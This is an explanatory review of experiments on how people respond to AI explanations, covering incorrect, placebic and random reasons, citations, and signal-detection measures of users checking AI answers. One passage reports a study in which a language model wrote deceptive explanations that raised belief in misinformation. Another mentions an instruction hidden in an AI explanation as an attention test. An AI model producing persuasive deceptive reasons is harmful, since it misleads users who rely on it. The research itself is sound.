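Because the AI was always right, every mistake participants made with its help was a rejection of correct advice. They rejected 14.0% of answers with incorrect reasons and 7.5% of those with correct reasons (p = 0.021). But they also rejected 12.1% of answers with no reason, which is not reliably different from 14.0% (p = 0.293). The clearest harm from incorrect reasons was therefore that participants missed the help correct ones would have given.

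After the AI was removed, participants who had seen incorrect reasons were 9.2 percentage points less accurate than those who had seen correct ones. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), and Spitzer and colleagues report that the data do not support their hypothesis that incorrect reasons would lower later performance. The preprint, *Don't be Fooled* (2024), described the same p-value as significant and claimed support for the hypothesis. The published version corrects this in its results, but its abstract still refers to "impaired procedural knowledge", by which the researchers mean a reduced ability to do the task alone.

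Most of the gap in final accuracy seems to have existed before participants saw any reasons. Subtracting each group's improvement from its final accuracy gives first-test scores of about 58.8% for the group that later saw correct reasons and 52.1% for the group that saw incorrect ones, a difference of about 6.7 points. The first group improved by only 2.5 points more than the second, which is little evidence that incorrect reasons damaged later decisions. The initial difference may also have contributed to the difference in accuracy while the AI was present.

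Participants who saw only false reasons still improved by 11.2 points, which may have been because they had other ways to learn the styles. The AI correctly labelled 12 buildings, so they could learn what Art Nouveau looks like from the photographs and ignore the text. They had also read accurate descriptions at the start.

All three groups with AI support did worse once they lost it. Accuracy fell by 22.5 points in the group that had seen only answers, 20.0 in the group that had also seen correct reasons and 22.7 in the group that had also seen incorrect ones. The fall after incorrect reasons was practically the same as after no reasons, though Spitzer and colleagues emphasise that it was the greatest of the three.

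The written descriptions offer better evidence that incorrect reasons affected what people understood. Participants who saw incorrect reasons scored lower than those who saw only the AI's answers (54.6% against 62.4%, p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons). The difference between the groups that saw incorrect and correct reasons was smaller and not significant (p = 0.104). A language model graded the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human graders.

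A low score does not show that someone believed a false reason, though. A participant could get a low mark for writing that Art Nouveau buildings are symmetrical, or for writing very little because the AI's reasons had been confusing. Researchers could separate these cases by counting how often participants repeated features from the false reasons. If many did, the researchers would have found people who kept a right answer for a wrong reason, and a debriefing would need to correct those people's false beliefs.

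A stronger test of later decisions would give the same false reason throughout and then show participants buildings for which it leads to the wrong answer. If the AI had always cited symmetry for Art Nouveau, people who had learned that rule would mistake a symmetrical Georgian house for Art Nouveau. With randomly chosen buildings, many people could believe a false rule but never need to apply it.

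### Reasons that persuade

People's ability to judge an answer themselves may affect whether a false reason persuades them. In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) gave 162 people an unreliable system for a task where they could hardly tell whether it was right. People who saw potentially misleading explanations trusted the system more than those who saw only its predictions, and they more often changed their answers to match its predictions.

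The opposite happened in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, in which Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether a Eurovision Song Contest entry was a winner or a loser. Some saw what the researchers call bogus explanations, which sound plausible but do not reflect how the AI reached its prediction. These participants were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation, and tended towards their own intuitive choices. Most people have an opinion about a pop song, so they could compare the AI's reasons with their own view.

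Neither study isolates the harm of a false reason, because both compared explanations with no explanation. Any explanation, true or false, might have had a similar effect. A bogus explanation can also be accurate about the song and false only about the AI.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry and colleagues had a language model write deceptive explanations to support false verdicts on news headlines. These explanations were more convincing than honest ones and could increase belief in misinformation. The version published in 2025 reports data from 589 people. Participants found deceptive explanations less credible when the reason did not logically support the verdict, so at least some of them must have considered the argument.

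In that experiment, the false reasons supported false answers, so it is a good test of persuasion but can't show whether people would discard a bad reason and keep a good answer. Results from noisy explanations may underestimate what a deliberate deceiver could do. In the logic puzzles, the AI's explanation described a group of flower names as colours, and nobody had tried to make that claim convincing. Someone who wants to deceive can try many reasons and use the one that people are least likely to question.

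### When checking is worth the effort

The cost-benefit account that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested with mazes amounts to a rule, under which people check an AI's answer if:

chance that checking corrects the decision × value of the correction > effort of checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes the related argument that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer. An explanation can do this well in a maze. A person who follows the suggested route and hits a wall has found a fault in the explanation and learned that the answer is wrong.

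When an AI gives a wrong reason for a right answer, a person may see at a glance that the reason is faulty but lack the knowledge to check the answer. Extending the cost-benefit account to include the effort of checking each one gives four predictions about what people will do when the AI is right.

| | Answer is easy to verify | Answer is hard to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the reason is easy to see | Keep the answer and discard the reason | Doubt or reject the answer |
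| Fault in the reason is hard to see | Keep the answer, and perhaps the false reason too | Keep both |

The results for non-experts in the bird study fit the right-hand column. They could easily spot mismatched photographs but could not verify the species, and they followed correct advice much less often. When the fault was in the text, they nearly always kept the AI's answer. Making faults easier to see would have helped them only if they could also have verified the answer.

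Kim and colleagues' study of factual questions also supports the account. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A contradiction is easy to spot because the reader only has to compare one sentence with another. But the contradictions occurred only beside wrong answers, and the bird study suggests that contradictions beside right answers might have led people to reject those too.

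The logic puzzles fit this account less well. Cabitza and colleagues expected participants to be able to check the AI's answers easily, in which case they should have kept the right answer whatever explanation came with it. The puzzles may have been harder than the researchers thought, since people working alone usually failed the similar puzzles that Fregosi and colleagues used. If the answers were hard to verify, the account predicts the drop in accuracy among participants who noticed the fault. However, deciding that the puzzles were hard only after seeing the result makes the account difficult to refute. Researchers would need to measure beforehand how much effort checking takes, for instance by timing a separate group as they look for the fault and verify the answer.

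The X-ray study is also hard to reconcile with this account. The participants had medical training, and Kayser and colleagues doubled the pay of those who performed in the top 20%, so participants should have been able to check the explanations and had good reason to. Yet they spent no more time on poor explanations than on good ones and remained too ready to agree with text. This is consistent with the account if reading an X-ray closely enough to overrule the AI takes a lot of effort even for a trained doctor. But the account does not explain why participants gave text more credit than heat maps, unless faults in text are harder to find.

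In the architecture study, participants had little financial reason to check. They earned £2.25 for about 15 minutes' work, roughly a quarter of a penny per second, plus 4 pence for each correct classification. Suppose a participant expected the AI to be wrong one time in ten and thought that rereading the style descriptions would always expose the error. The check would be worth 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 pence, or less than two seconds of paid time. People do not value their time so exactly, and many like to be right, but carefully comparing the reason with the description takes much longer than two seconds.

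The calculation covers only the decision in front of the participant. Someone who already accepts that a building is Art Nouveau gains nothing on that building by learning that the reason given for it is false. The benefit comes later, when they have to classify another building alone. In this study, each of the six later buildings carried the same 4-pence bonus, so learning the right features could have been worth up to 24 pence to a participant who thought ahead. On the cost-benefit account, people who consider only the current answer will leave false reasons unchecked most often when they already trust the answer, even if they would have checked an answer they doubted.

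## Empty explanations and random citations

Someone who accepts a reason without checking it may be responding to its content, or only to the fact that the AI gave a reason. Comparing people who see an explanation with people who see none can't separate these two causes. Those who see an explanation have more to read, spend longer on the screen and may get the impression that the system can justify itself. Any of these could raise their trust even if they take in none of the content.

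Researchers can separate the effects by adding a group that sees a placebic explanation:

informative − none = (placebic − none) + (informative − placebic)

Comparing placebic explanations with no explanation measures the effect of giving any reason at all, and comparing informative explanations with placebic ones measures the effect of the reason's content.

Some studies use random content instead, such as a citation taken from the answer to someone else's question. Their results are harder to interpret because random content can mislead people. If people do better with relevant content, that content may have helped them, or the random content may have made the other group do worse.

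### The photocopier experiment

The idea of a placebic reason comes from social psychology. In 1978, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz studied 120 people who were about to use a library photocopier. A researcher asked to go first, with either five or 20 pages to copy, and gave an empty reason, a real one or none. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, give the results for five pages:

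| Reason | Wording after "May I use the xerox machine" | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60% |
| Placebic | "because I have to make copies" | 93% |
| Real | "because I'm in a rush" | 94% |

The real reason raised agreement by 34 percentage points, and the empty one raised it by 33. Without the placebic group, the whole increase would have seemed to come from learning that the researcher was in a rush.

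The figures of 93% and 94% are too imprecise to show that the two reasons worked equally well. If the 120 people were spread evenly over the six conditions, each figure is based on about 20 people, and the real reason could have been up to about 15 points better than the empty one without the difference appearing in the results.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) summarises the experiment as also showing that people accepted less informative excuses for smaller inconveniences. Langer and her colleagues proposed that people consider a reason carefully only when something prompts them to, and a request to copy 20 pages might do that. This resembles the cost-benefit account of checking, since someone asked for only a minute at a photocopier has little to gain by weighing the reason.

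However, the people at the photocopier were deciding whether to let a stranger go first, not whether a claim was true. Agreeing after hearing an empty reason was not a mistake in the way that accepting a wrong answer from an AI is. The experiment shows that people can comply with a request without weighing the reason for it, but it doesn't show that an empty reason makes them believe something false.

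### Empty reasons in a meal planner

Eiband and colleagues believed their study was the first to test placebic explanations in an intelligent system. They had 30 people use a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all foods. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw real ones, which described how the app supposedly used the mother's details to calculate calories and nutritional values, and how certain it was of each recommendation.

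| Number of participants, out of 10 | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Strongly agreed | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eiband and colleagues conclude that placebic explanations may produce levels of trust similar to real ones. They describe the results without significance tests because the groups were small. The salad choices are the only measure of reliance, and the difference between zero out of ten and four out of ten has a p-value of about 0.09 by Fisher's exact test. Twice as many people strongly agreed that they trusted the app when its explanations were real as when they were placebic, so content may also have mattered.

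The placebic explanations were also not quite empty. According to one, the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The group without explanations saw the app's recommendation but not this claim. The four people who chose the salad after placebic explanations said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been acting on information the researchers had not meant to give.

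The placebic group and the group with real explanations chose the salad equally often but for different reasons, which suggest that some participants did weigh the explanations. Three people in the placebic group said the information was not enough to justify overriding the mother's preferences. In the group with real explanations, those who chose the salad cited the system's high certainty, and five others said they noticed the certainty but thought the advantage over the alternatives was too small.

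Later results are mixed, according to a literature review by Shymanski and colleagues. Pias and colleagues found that people agreed with an AI classifier much more when they saw placebic explanations than when they saw none. Bingjie Liu found that these explanations increased trust when people thought they came from a human, but not when people thought they came from a machine. If Liu's result generalizes, the photocopier effect may depend partly on politeness towards people.

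### Random bar charts as a placebo

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) used random content as their placebo. A feature attribution explanation scores each input, such as the number of bedrooms in a flat, by how much it influenced a model's prediction. In each of ten trials, participants saw bar charts of these scores for two models that predicted Airbnb prices, and chose the model they thought would be more accurate in the real world.

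The researchers tested both models on listings in New York. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, so the New York model was the right choice. They recruited 796 people and gave each of them one of four kinds of chart. Three kinds came from real methods: ridge regression, lasso regression and SHAP, a widely used way of dividing a prediction among its inputs. The fourth showed random scores.

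| Correct choices | SHAP scores | Lasso scores | Ridge scores | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With 19 features | 52.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% | 49.5% |
| With 27 features | 69.5% | 54.3% | 46.7% | 60.2% |
| Overall | 61.6% | 54.2% | 50.9% | 54.8% |

With 27 features, SHAP improved accuracy by 9.3 points over the random scores shown to the placebo group. Without that group, SHAP would be compared with guessing, which would be right 50% of the time, and would seem to add 19.5 points. Lasso would also seem to help slightly, although people did better with random scores than with Lasso.

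Participants shown random scores were right 60.2% of the time, even though the charts contained no information about the models. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these participants chose the model with the lower displayed error, despite instructions not to rely on it. That strategy gives the right answer in six out of ten trials with 27 features and five out of ten with 19, which almost exactly matches the group's performance. Using random scores as a placebo therefore revealed a cue unrelated to the explanations.

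The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether a meaningless chart is better or worse than no chart. A participant who saw the longest random bar beside "bedrooms" could believe that bedrooms mattered most to the model, and choose the wrong model because of it. Some of SHAP's advantage may come from random scores misleading participants in this way.

Shymanski and colleagues regard random, misleading and false explanations as generally unsuitable baselines. They are right if the aim is to measure the effect of merely having an explanation. Random content is more useful for testing whether people check explanations, because an empty (placebic) explanation contains no false claim for them to catch.

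### Satisfaction with empty explanations

Many evaluations of explainable AI rely on user satisfaction ratings. In two papers posted in November and December 2025, Shymanski and colleagues tested whether these ratings distinguish empty explanations from what they call "actionable" explanations, which people can learn from.

In the November paper, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* by Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), participants practised two tactics on chess puzzles with an AI assistant that recommended a move when they made a mistake, and then solved puzzles alone. One placebic explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", which people could already infer from the recommendation. The actionable explanation for the same puzzle was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

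The data do not support the abstract's claim to demonstrate that most explanations increase satisfaction, whatever their quality or correctness. Across 96 survey responses, satisfaction with the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups given no explanations, placebic explanations and actionable explanations (p = 0.851), and neither did satisfaction with the practice (p = 0.504). The researchers themselves report that their hypothesis about higher satisfaction failed. They also tested no incorrect explanations, so the study cannot show whether correctness affects satisfaction.

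People scored higher on the test after actionable explanations (0.129 on average) than after placebic ones (0.102, p = 0.024). Each score combined speed with the number of moves a person needed. The group without explanations averaged 0.110, which was not significantly different from the actionable group. During practice, people with placebic explanations had scored highest, at 0.130, but they did not keep this advantage when the assistant was gone.

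In the December paper, 189 people chose the ages at which imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. After each practice answer, everyone saw the best age. A third saw only that, a third also saw a placebic explanation, and a third also saw an actionable one. For a person who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation was that filing at 70 gives the most benefits in the long run. The actionable one was that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments.

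| Measure | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in practice, in years | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Average error in the test, in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In the test, the actionable group made smaller errors than the placebic group (p = 0.0025), but its advantage over the group without explanations was not significant (p = 0.073).

The abstract states that users found placebic and actionable explanations equally satisfying. A non-significant difference would not show this, so Shymanski and colleagues also ran equivalence tests to check whether any difference was smaller than a chosen margin of half a point on a seven-point scale. The tests showed equivalence for satisfaction with the assistant (p = 0.048). For satisfaction with the practice and the perceived power of the explanations, the study found neither a difference nor equivalence.

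The one rating that passed may also be a poor measure of explanations, because two of the three statements it averaged were about enjoying the assistant or the collaboration. People could enjoy a pleasant assistant just as much even if it taught them nothing.

Participants who rated the explanations as more powerful made smaller errors in the test (r = −0.32). Shymanski and colleagues take this as a sign that ratings follow performance rather than the quality of the explanations. This is plausible because participants had seen their errors and bonuses before filling in the survey, but people who learned more from the explanations would also have had good reason to rate them highly.

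Neither study found that people were more satisfied with placebic explanations than with no explanation. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that satisfaction ratings are insensitive to an explanation's content than the claim that empty explanations increase satisfaction.

### A placebo test without people

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on explanations of energy forecasts. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations and also made all 2,730 judgements, with no human judges. The models were instructed to judge as someone with a limited background in machine learning.

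In the placebo experiment, which accounts for 600 of the judgements, the models estimated how large a forecast's error would be. They received either no written explanation, the explanation for that forecast, or one written for a different week. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For the same forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
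| For a different forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, whatever its content. The evidence for this is weak, even for language models. The real explanation raised confidence significantly (p = 0.002), but the effect of the borrowed one narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The lack of a significant difference between the two (p = 0.12) does not show that they had the same effect.

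The researchers acknowledge that the results are at most an analogue of human behaviour. They suspect that people would be more easily influenced by fluent text, but the study had no human participants, so it provides no evidence about users' trust or checking. Its placebo, an explanation borrowed from another case, would still be useful in a study with people because it matches the real explanation in style, length and vocabulary, which a one-line placebic explanation usually does not. It may also describe a different prediction from the one on the screen, which would give participants a mismatch to notice.

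### Plausible reasons that did not persuade

The Eurovision experiment by Spillner and colleagues provides some evidence that people don't follow an AI more just because it gives a reason, although this evidence is weaker than the study's summary suggests. Its 80 participants used the lyrics and a 20-second clip to guess whether each of ten songs had come first or last in the contest. They then saw an AI's predictions and could change their answers. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 50%, so following it was no better than guessing.

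To write the bogus explanations, the researchers picked a random line from each song's lyrics and had ChatGPT explain the prediction as though that line had influenced it most. Some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery or the tempo, even though the AI supposedly had access only to the artist, the country and the lyrics. No participant pointed this out, and most of the 23 who commented found the explanations at least somewhat plausible.

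Seven of the 40 people who saw explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw none. On average, both groups switched in 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Spillner and colleagues found no statistical difference, so the study does not establish that bogus explanations reduce reliance. The explanations were plausible and people seem to have read them, but they did not noticeably increase reliance.

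The reported rise in trust is also uncertain. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, which was scored from −2 to 2. The median score was −0.22 with explanations and −0.55 without, so people who saw explanations distrusted the system slightly less, but they were more pessimistic about its chances of predicting the next winner.

Two features of the experiment may explain why the reasons had so little influence. Spillner and colleagues suggest that participants were reluctant to change their answers because they had already committed to them. In the meal planner, people saw the app's recommendation before they chose, so they had no earlier answer to defend. Participants in the song experiment were also fairly good at the task. By chance, the group that would later see explanations got 70% of the songs right on their own, compared with 63% in the other group, so it needed less help.

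Researchers now study the gap between reported trust and behaviour in its own right. Lukassen and colleagues cite *Not All Trust Is the Same* (2026), a later paper from Spillner's group, as evidence that people's reported trust in an AI does not always match whether they follow it.

### Random citations

A citation can influence people who don't read the source, because it suggests that a source exists. In the 2024 search study, the source that did not support the answer always appeared alongside other faults. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) varied only the citations.

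About 300 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT and were cut to three sentences if necessary. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Each citation was a number, and moving the mouse over it displayed a web address.

For relevant citations, the researchers searched the web for the text of the answer and used the top results. Nobody confirmed that these pages supported the answer. Random citations came from the results for earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about mortgages.

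Answers with no citations had an average trust rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for one citation and 8.17 for five. The difference between one and five was not significant. In a regression that adjusted for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.394 points compared with none, and random ones lowered it by 0.268 points compared with relevant ones. This splits the effect in the same way as the formula for placebic explanations:

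0.394 = 0.126 (random − none) + 0.268 (relevant − random)

On these figures, about two-thirds of the increase depended on relevance. Ding and colleagues nevertheless report that even random citations increased trust. The regression provides little support for that claim, because 0.126 is not much larger than the standard errors of the other two differences, both about 0.09.

There is a problem with the apparent effect of relevance, too. Random and relevant citations looked the same until someone moved the mouse over them, and participants did this for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. If relevance changed only those ratings, it must have changed them by about 2.7 points to produce an average difference of 0.268:

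0.268 ÷ 0.098 ≈ 2.7

Answers whose random citations participants had looked at averaged 7.55. To account for the difference, answers whose relevant citations they had looked at would have had to average about 10.3, on a scale that ends at 10. Seeing an irrelevant address might also have made people trust later answers less, but Ding and colleagues tested this and found no significant change. Much of the difference was therefore probably due to chance differences between the 87 people who had random citations and the 110 who had relevant ones. The regression would understate the likelihood of this because it treats ten ratings from one person as independent.

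Since most participants saw only numbers, it makes more sense to combine the two groups. Citations then raised trust by about 0.4 points, and for most answers only their presence can have caused this. The experiment could have measured the effect of relevance better by showing everyone the addresses.

It also can't show whether the added trust was misplaced, because the researchers did not record which answers were correct.

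### People who look at citations

Looking up a citation is more direct evidence of checking than a rating is. In the citation experiment, 83 of the 197 people who had citations looked at at least one. The share was 25% among people with one citation per answer and 58% among those with five. Some of this difference may come from accidental hovering, since a mouse is more likely to pass over five numbers than one.

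Ding and colleagues refer to these mouse movements as checks, but they did not record whether anyone opened a page. A person can sometimes tell from a web address that a source is about the wrong topic, but has to read a relevant page to find out whether it supports the answer. Most participants in the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues did read the documents when they were part of the task.

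People who looked at citations gave lower trust ratings. The abstract describes this as a decrease in trust when participants checked, which sounds as if checking lowered their trust. But under the paper's own theory, low trust leads to checking, because people who trust an answer have less reason to monitor it.

Scepticism alone could produce the result. Suppose people doubt 100 answers and rate them 6, and accept 900 and rate them 8. They look at the citations for 30% of the answers they doubt and 5% of those they accept, and what they find never changes a rating.

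| Citations | Doubtful answers | Accepted answers | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at | 30 | 45 | 7.2 |
| Not looked at | 70 | 855 | 7.8 |

The answers with checked citations have lower ratings even though checking had no effect on anyone.

People who check citations may differ in other ways from people who don't. In this experiment, men, liberals and city-dwellers looked at citations more often. Participants also chose their own questions, so someone who asked about a subject they cared about may have been both more critical of the answer and more curious about its source.

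This selection also undermines another comparison. People who had looked at an answer's random citations trusted it no more than an answer without citations (7.55 against 7.73, p = 0.38). Ding and colleagues conclude that a random citation doesn't increase trust in an answer once someone has checked the citation. But people may have looked because they already doubted the answer, and they might have rated it just as low without looking.

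The same data allow a fairer comparison, limited to the first answer each person checked. Before that check, nothing on the screen reveals whether the citations are random, so people with random and relevant citations should have similar reasons for checking. If the first answer checked was rated lower when its citation was random, people probably noticed the mismatch and held it against the answer. Later checks are less comparable because someone who has already found an irrelevant citation may stop checking, and participants with random citations did make fewer checks overall.

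Even that comparison would cover only people who choose to check. To learn how checking affects everyone else, researchers would have to randomly select which answers participants must check before rating them.

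## Whether the results show that users check

Noisy explanations often make people accept fewer answers. People may have noticed the faults, or an unexpected warning may have made them cautious about every answer. Cautious people reject more incorrect answers, which looks like an improvement, but they also reject more correct ones. Researchers have to separate general caution from the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones before they can find out whether people check.

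### Discrimination and caution

Signal detection theory can separate the two. It assumes that a person forms an impression of how likely each answer is to be right. Correct answers make a better impression on average, but some wrong answers make a better impression than some correct ones. The person accepts an answer when the impression is better than a cut-off, called the criterion.

The calculation needs only the share of correct answers that people accept (the hit rate, H) and the share of incorrect answers that they accept (the false-alarm rate, F). The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, written d′, measures discrimination, and c is the criterion:

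d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means people accept correct and incorrect answers equally often. A negative c means they tend to accept answers, and a positive c means they tend to reject them.

Suppose people with accurate explanations accept 85% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones. With noisy explanations, they accept 70% and 40%.

Accurate: d′ = 1.036 − 0.253 ≈ 0.78, and c = −½ × (1.036 + 0.253) ≈ −0.64

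Noisy: d′ = 0.524 + 0.253 ≈ 0.78, and c = −½ × (0.524 − 0.253) ≈ −0.14

The noisy explanations made participants warier but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers grew from 25 to 30 percentage points, so simply subtracting one rate from the other would have wrongly suggested that they had improved.

The random hedges in the 2024 medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues show both patterns. These values follow from the acceptance rates in that experiment:

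| Hedge | d′ without the hedge | d′ with the hedge | c without the hedge | c with the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person ("I'm not sure, but") | 1.26 | 1.29 | −0.79 | −0.59 |
| General ("It's not clear, but") | 1.18 | 0.91 | −1.04 | −0.50 |

First-person hedges mainly moved the criterion, while general hedges also lowered d′.

Mismatched confidence should affect d′ more than an irrelevant caveat does. Swapping the confidence levels lowers d′, and can make it negative, for people who believe them, but not for people who ignore or check them. A stable d′ is therefore compatible with checking but doesn't prove it. In the worked example, some people may have found the fault, concluded that the system was careless and trusted all its answers less. They would have checked the explanation without getting better at judging the answers.

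The conclusion that discrimination stayed the same also depends on the assumption that impressions follow normal curves with equal spread. If the curves had another shape, a change of criterion alone could alter d′. Researchers can test the assumption by asking people to rate each answer from "definitely wrong" to "definitely right", then calculating the hit and false-alarm rates at every possible cut-off. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), a paper on systems that explain their recommendations, instead uses a sensitivity measure called A′, which it describes as non-parametric.

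d′ is also hard to estimate in short experiments. A person who accepts all five correct answers has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, gives the usual correction. It adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or about 92%. With both rates corrected this way, a person who accepts all five correct answers and two of five incorrect ones has a d′ of 1.59. Accepting a third incorrect answer lowers it to 1.17. Because one response can change d′ by 0.42, a single participant's d′ means very little in an experiment of this length.

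### Signal detection applied to AI advice

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used signal detection to reanalyse ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They counted only cases where a person's own judgement differed from the AI's, about a third of the total.

People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 20% of those where it was wrong (they kept their own answer in the other 80%). These averages imply a d′ of about 0.43 and a criterion c of about +0.63. This positive c is compatible with the negative c in the worked example, because that example also counts answers that people would have chosen anyway.

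Four of the datasets also included explanations, in 16 conditions with more than 50,000 further decisions. If people had used the explanations to catch mistakes, d′ should have been higher in those conditions. Berger and colleagues report no clear overall pattern in either d′ or c.

One of the 16 conditions used a noisy explanation. In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI that was 87% accurate. Some saw a heat map over the review's words, and others saw a random heat map. Berger and colleagues compared both groups with the same benchmark, in which one person and the AI decide separately and a second person breaks ties. People with the real heat map were about 4 percentage points more accurate than the benchmark (95% interval 0.8 to 7.3). For people with the random map, the interval runs from 2.9 points less accurate than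 the benchmark to 4.2 points more accurate. The two intervals overlap so much that the content of the heat map may have made no difference.

### What each measure can show

| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | People like or trust a response less when a component is noisy | Whether they know why, and whether they would act on it |
| Agreement with the AI | How often people end up with the AI's answer | Whether the AI influenced them |
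| Switching from a first answer | How often the AI changes people's minds | What they do when they already agree with it |
| Time | Some people were too quick to have read the explanation | What slower people did with the time |
| Naming the fault | Some people can find it | Whether they would have looked without the question |

Ratings can change while performance stays the same. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles, first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation of it. They could change their answer at each stage.

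| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy, while the explanation only made people more confident. The staged design is useful because it separates these two effects. However, no group took a third look at the puzzle without an explanation, so the extra time to think may have raised confidence by itself.

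Agreement rates are more informative when split by whether the AI was right. Cohen and colleagues did this in two further experiments, where they also recorded how often participants replaced a wrong AI answer with the right one. On logic problems from a law school admission test, participants who saw only the AI's answer agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. With explanations written by a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Greater willingness to accept the AI's answers could raise the first figure but not the second, so the increase in both is much better evidence that participants could tell right answers from wrong ones than a rise in agreement alone.

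Even so, participants may not have been checking the explanations for faults. A clear explanation can teach people how to approach a problem, and they might then solve it themselves. Each group also had only 20 people, and the result did not hold for visual puzzles, where people with explanations from a language model recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's errors, although the differences between conditions were not significant.

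Switching rates exclude coincidental agreement by counting only decisions where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, which leaves out most of the data. If people disagree with the AI a third of the time, an experiment with 20 questions gives about seven usable decisions per person. The excluded cases also matter, because people seem to read explanations least carefully when the AI agrees with them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants predicted whether university students would drop out. They spent about half as long (54%) on their final decision when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed.

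Asking for a first answer may change behaviour too. Participants in the same study who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to give it up. To avoid this, researchers can have a separate group answer without the AI. Suppose 40% of people working alone disagree with a correct AI answer, and 28% of those who see it do. Seeing the AI's answer has then changed the responses of 12 of every 40 people who would have disagreed, or 30%. Berger and colleagues used this method for datasets without first answers, but it can measure the effect only on groups, not on individuals.

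Time is a poor measure of checking because it depends on the length of the explanation and the difficulty of the question. In the dropout study, final decisions took four times as long with text explanations as with none, perhaps only because the text took time to read. Participants who decided in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds, probably because the slower decisions were harder.

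The dropout study also hid an instruction inside one of the AI's explanations, telling participants to choose the plainly wrong option. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow it. This suggests that most people did not read the explanation closely, but they had little reason to. It came with the easiest question, which every participant had already answered correctly and on which the AI agreed with them. Some of the 87% may also have read the instruction and dismissed it as a malfunction.

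Asking participants to name the fault comes closest to measuring whether they found it. But they learn from the question that a fault may exist, so they will look harder from then on, and some will report faults that aren't there. Researchers therefore need to ask about accurate explanations as well. A participant who reports a fault in 60% of noisy explanations and 50% of accurate ones has found few of the real faults.

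### Ten ratings from one person

The 160 participants in the 2024 search experiment each rated ten answers. Because some people give high marks to everything, these 1,600 ratings contain less information than one rating each from 1,600 people.

The intraclass correlation measures how much ratings from the same person resemble each other. It is the share of the total variation that comes from stable differences between people. With a correlation of 0.3 and ten ratings each, the effective sample size is:

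1,600 ÷ [1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3] = 1,600 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 430

The value of 0.3 is assumed but plausible. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, differences between people accounted for about a quarter of the variation in decision times that the other measured factors did not explain.

Łajewska and colleagues did not account for this dependence in their analyses of variance. If the correlation was 0.3, the true standard errors were about 1.9 times (the square root of 3.7) as large as the ones they used. The p-value for the effect of noise on satisfaction would then rise from 0.007 to about 0.16. The effect on usefulness had a p-value below 0.001 and might still be significant, but only if that p-value was below about 0.0002. If each person rated a component only once and that rating was copied into ten rows, the correlation would be 1 and the effective sample size would be 160.

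This correction applies when each participant sees only noisy or only accurate explanations. If everyone sees both, researchers can compare each person's responses to the two kinds, and differences in how generously people rate no longer distort the comparison.

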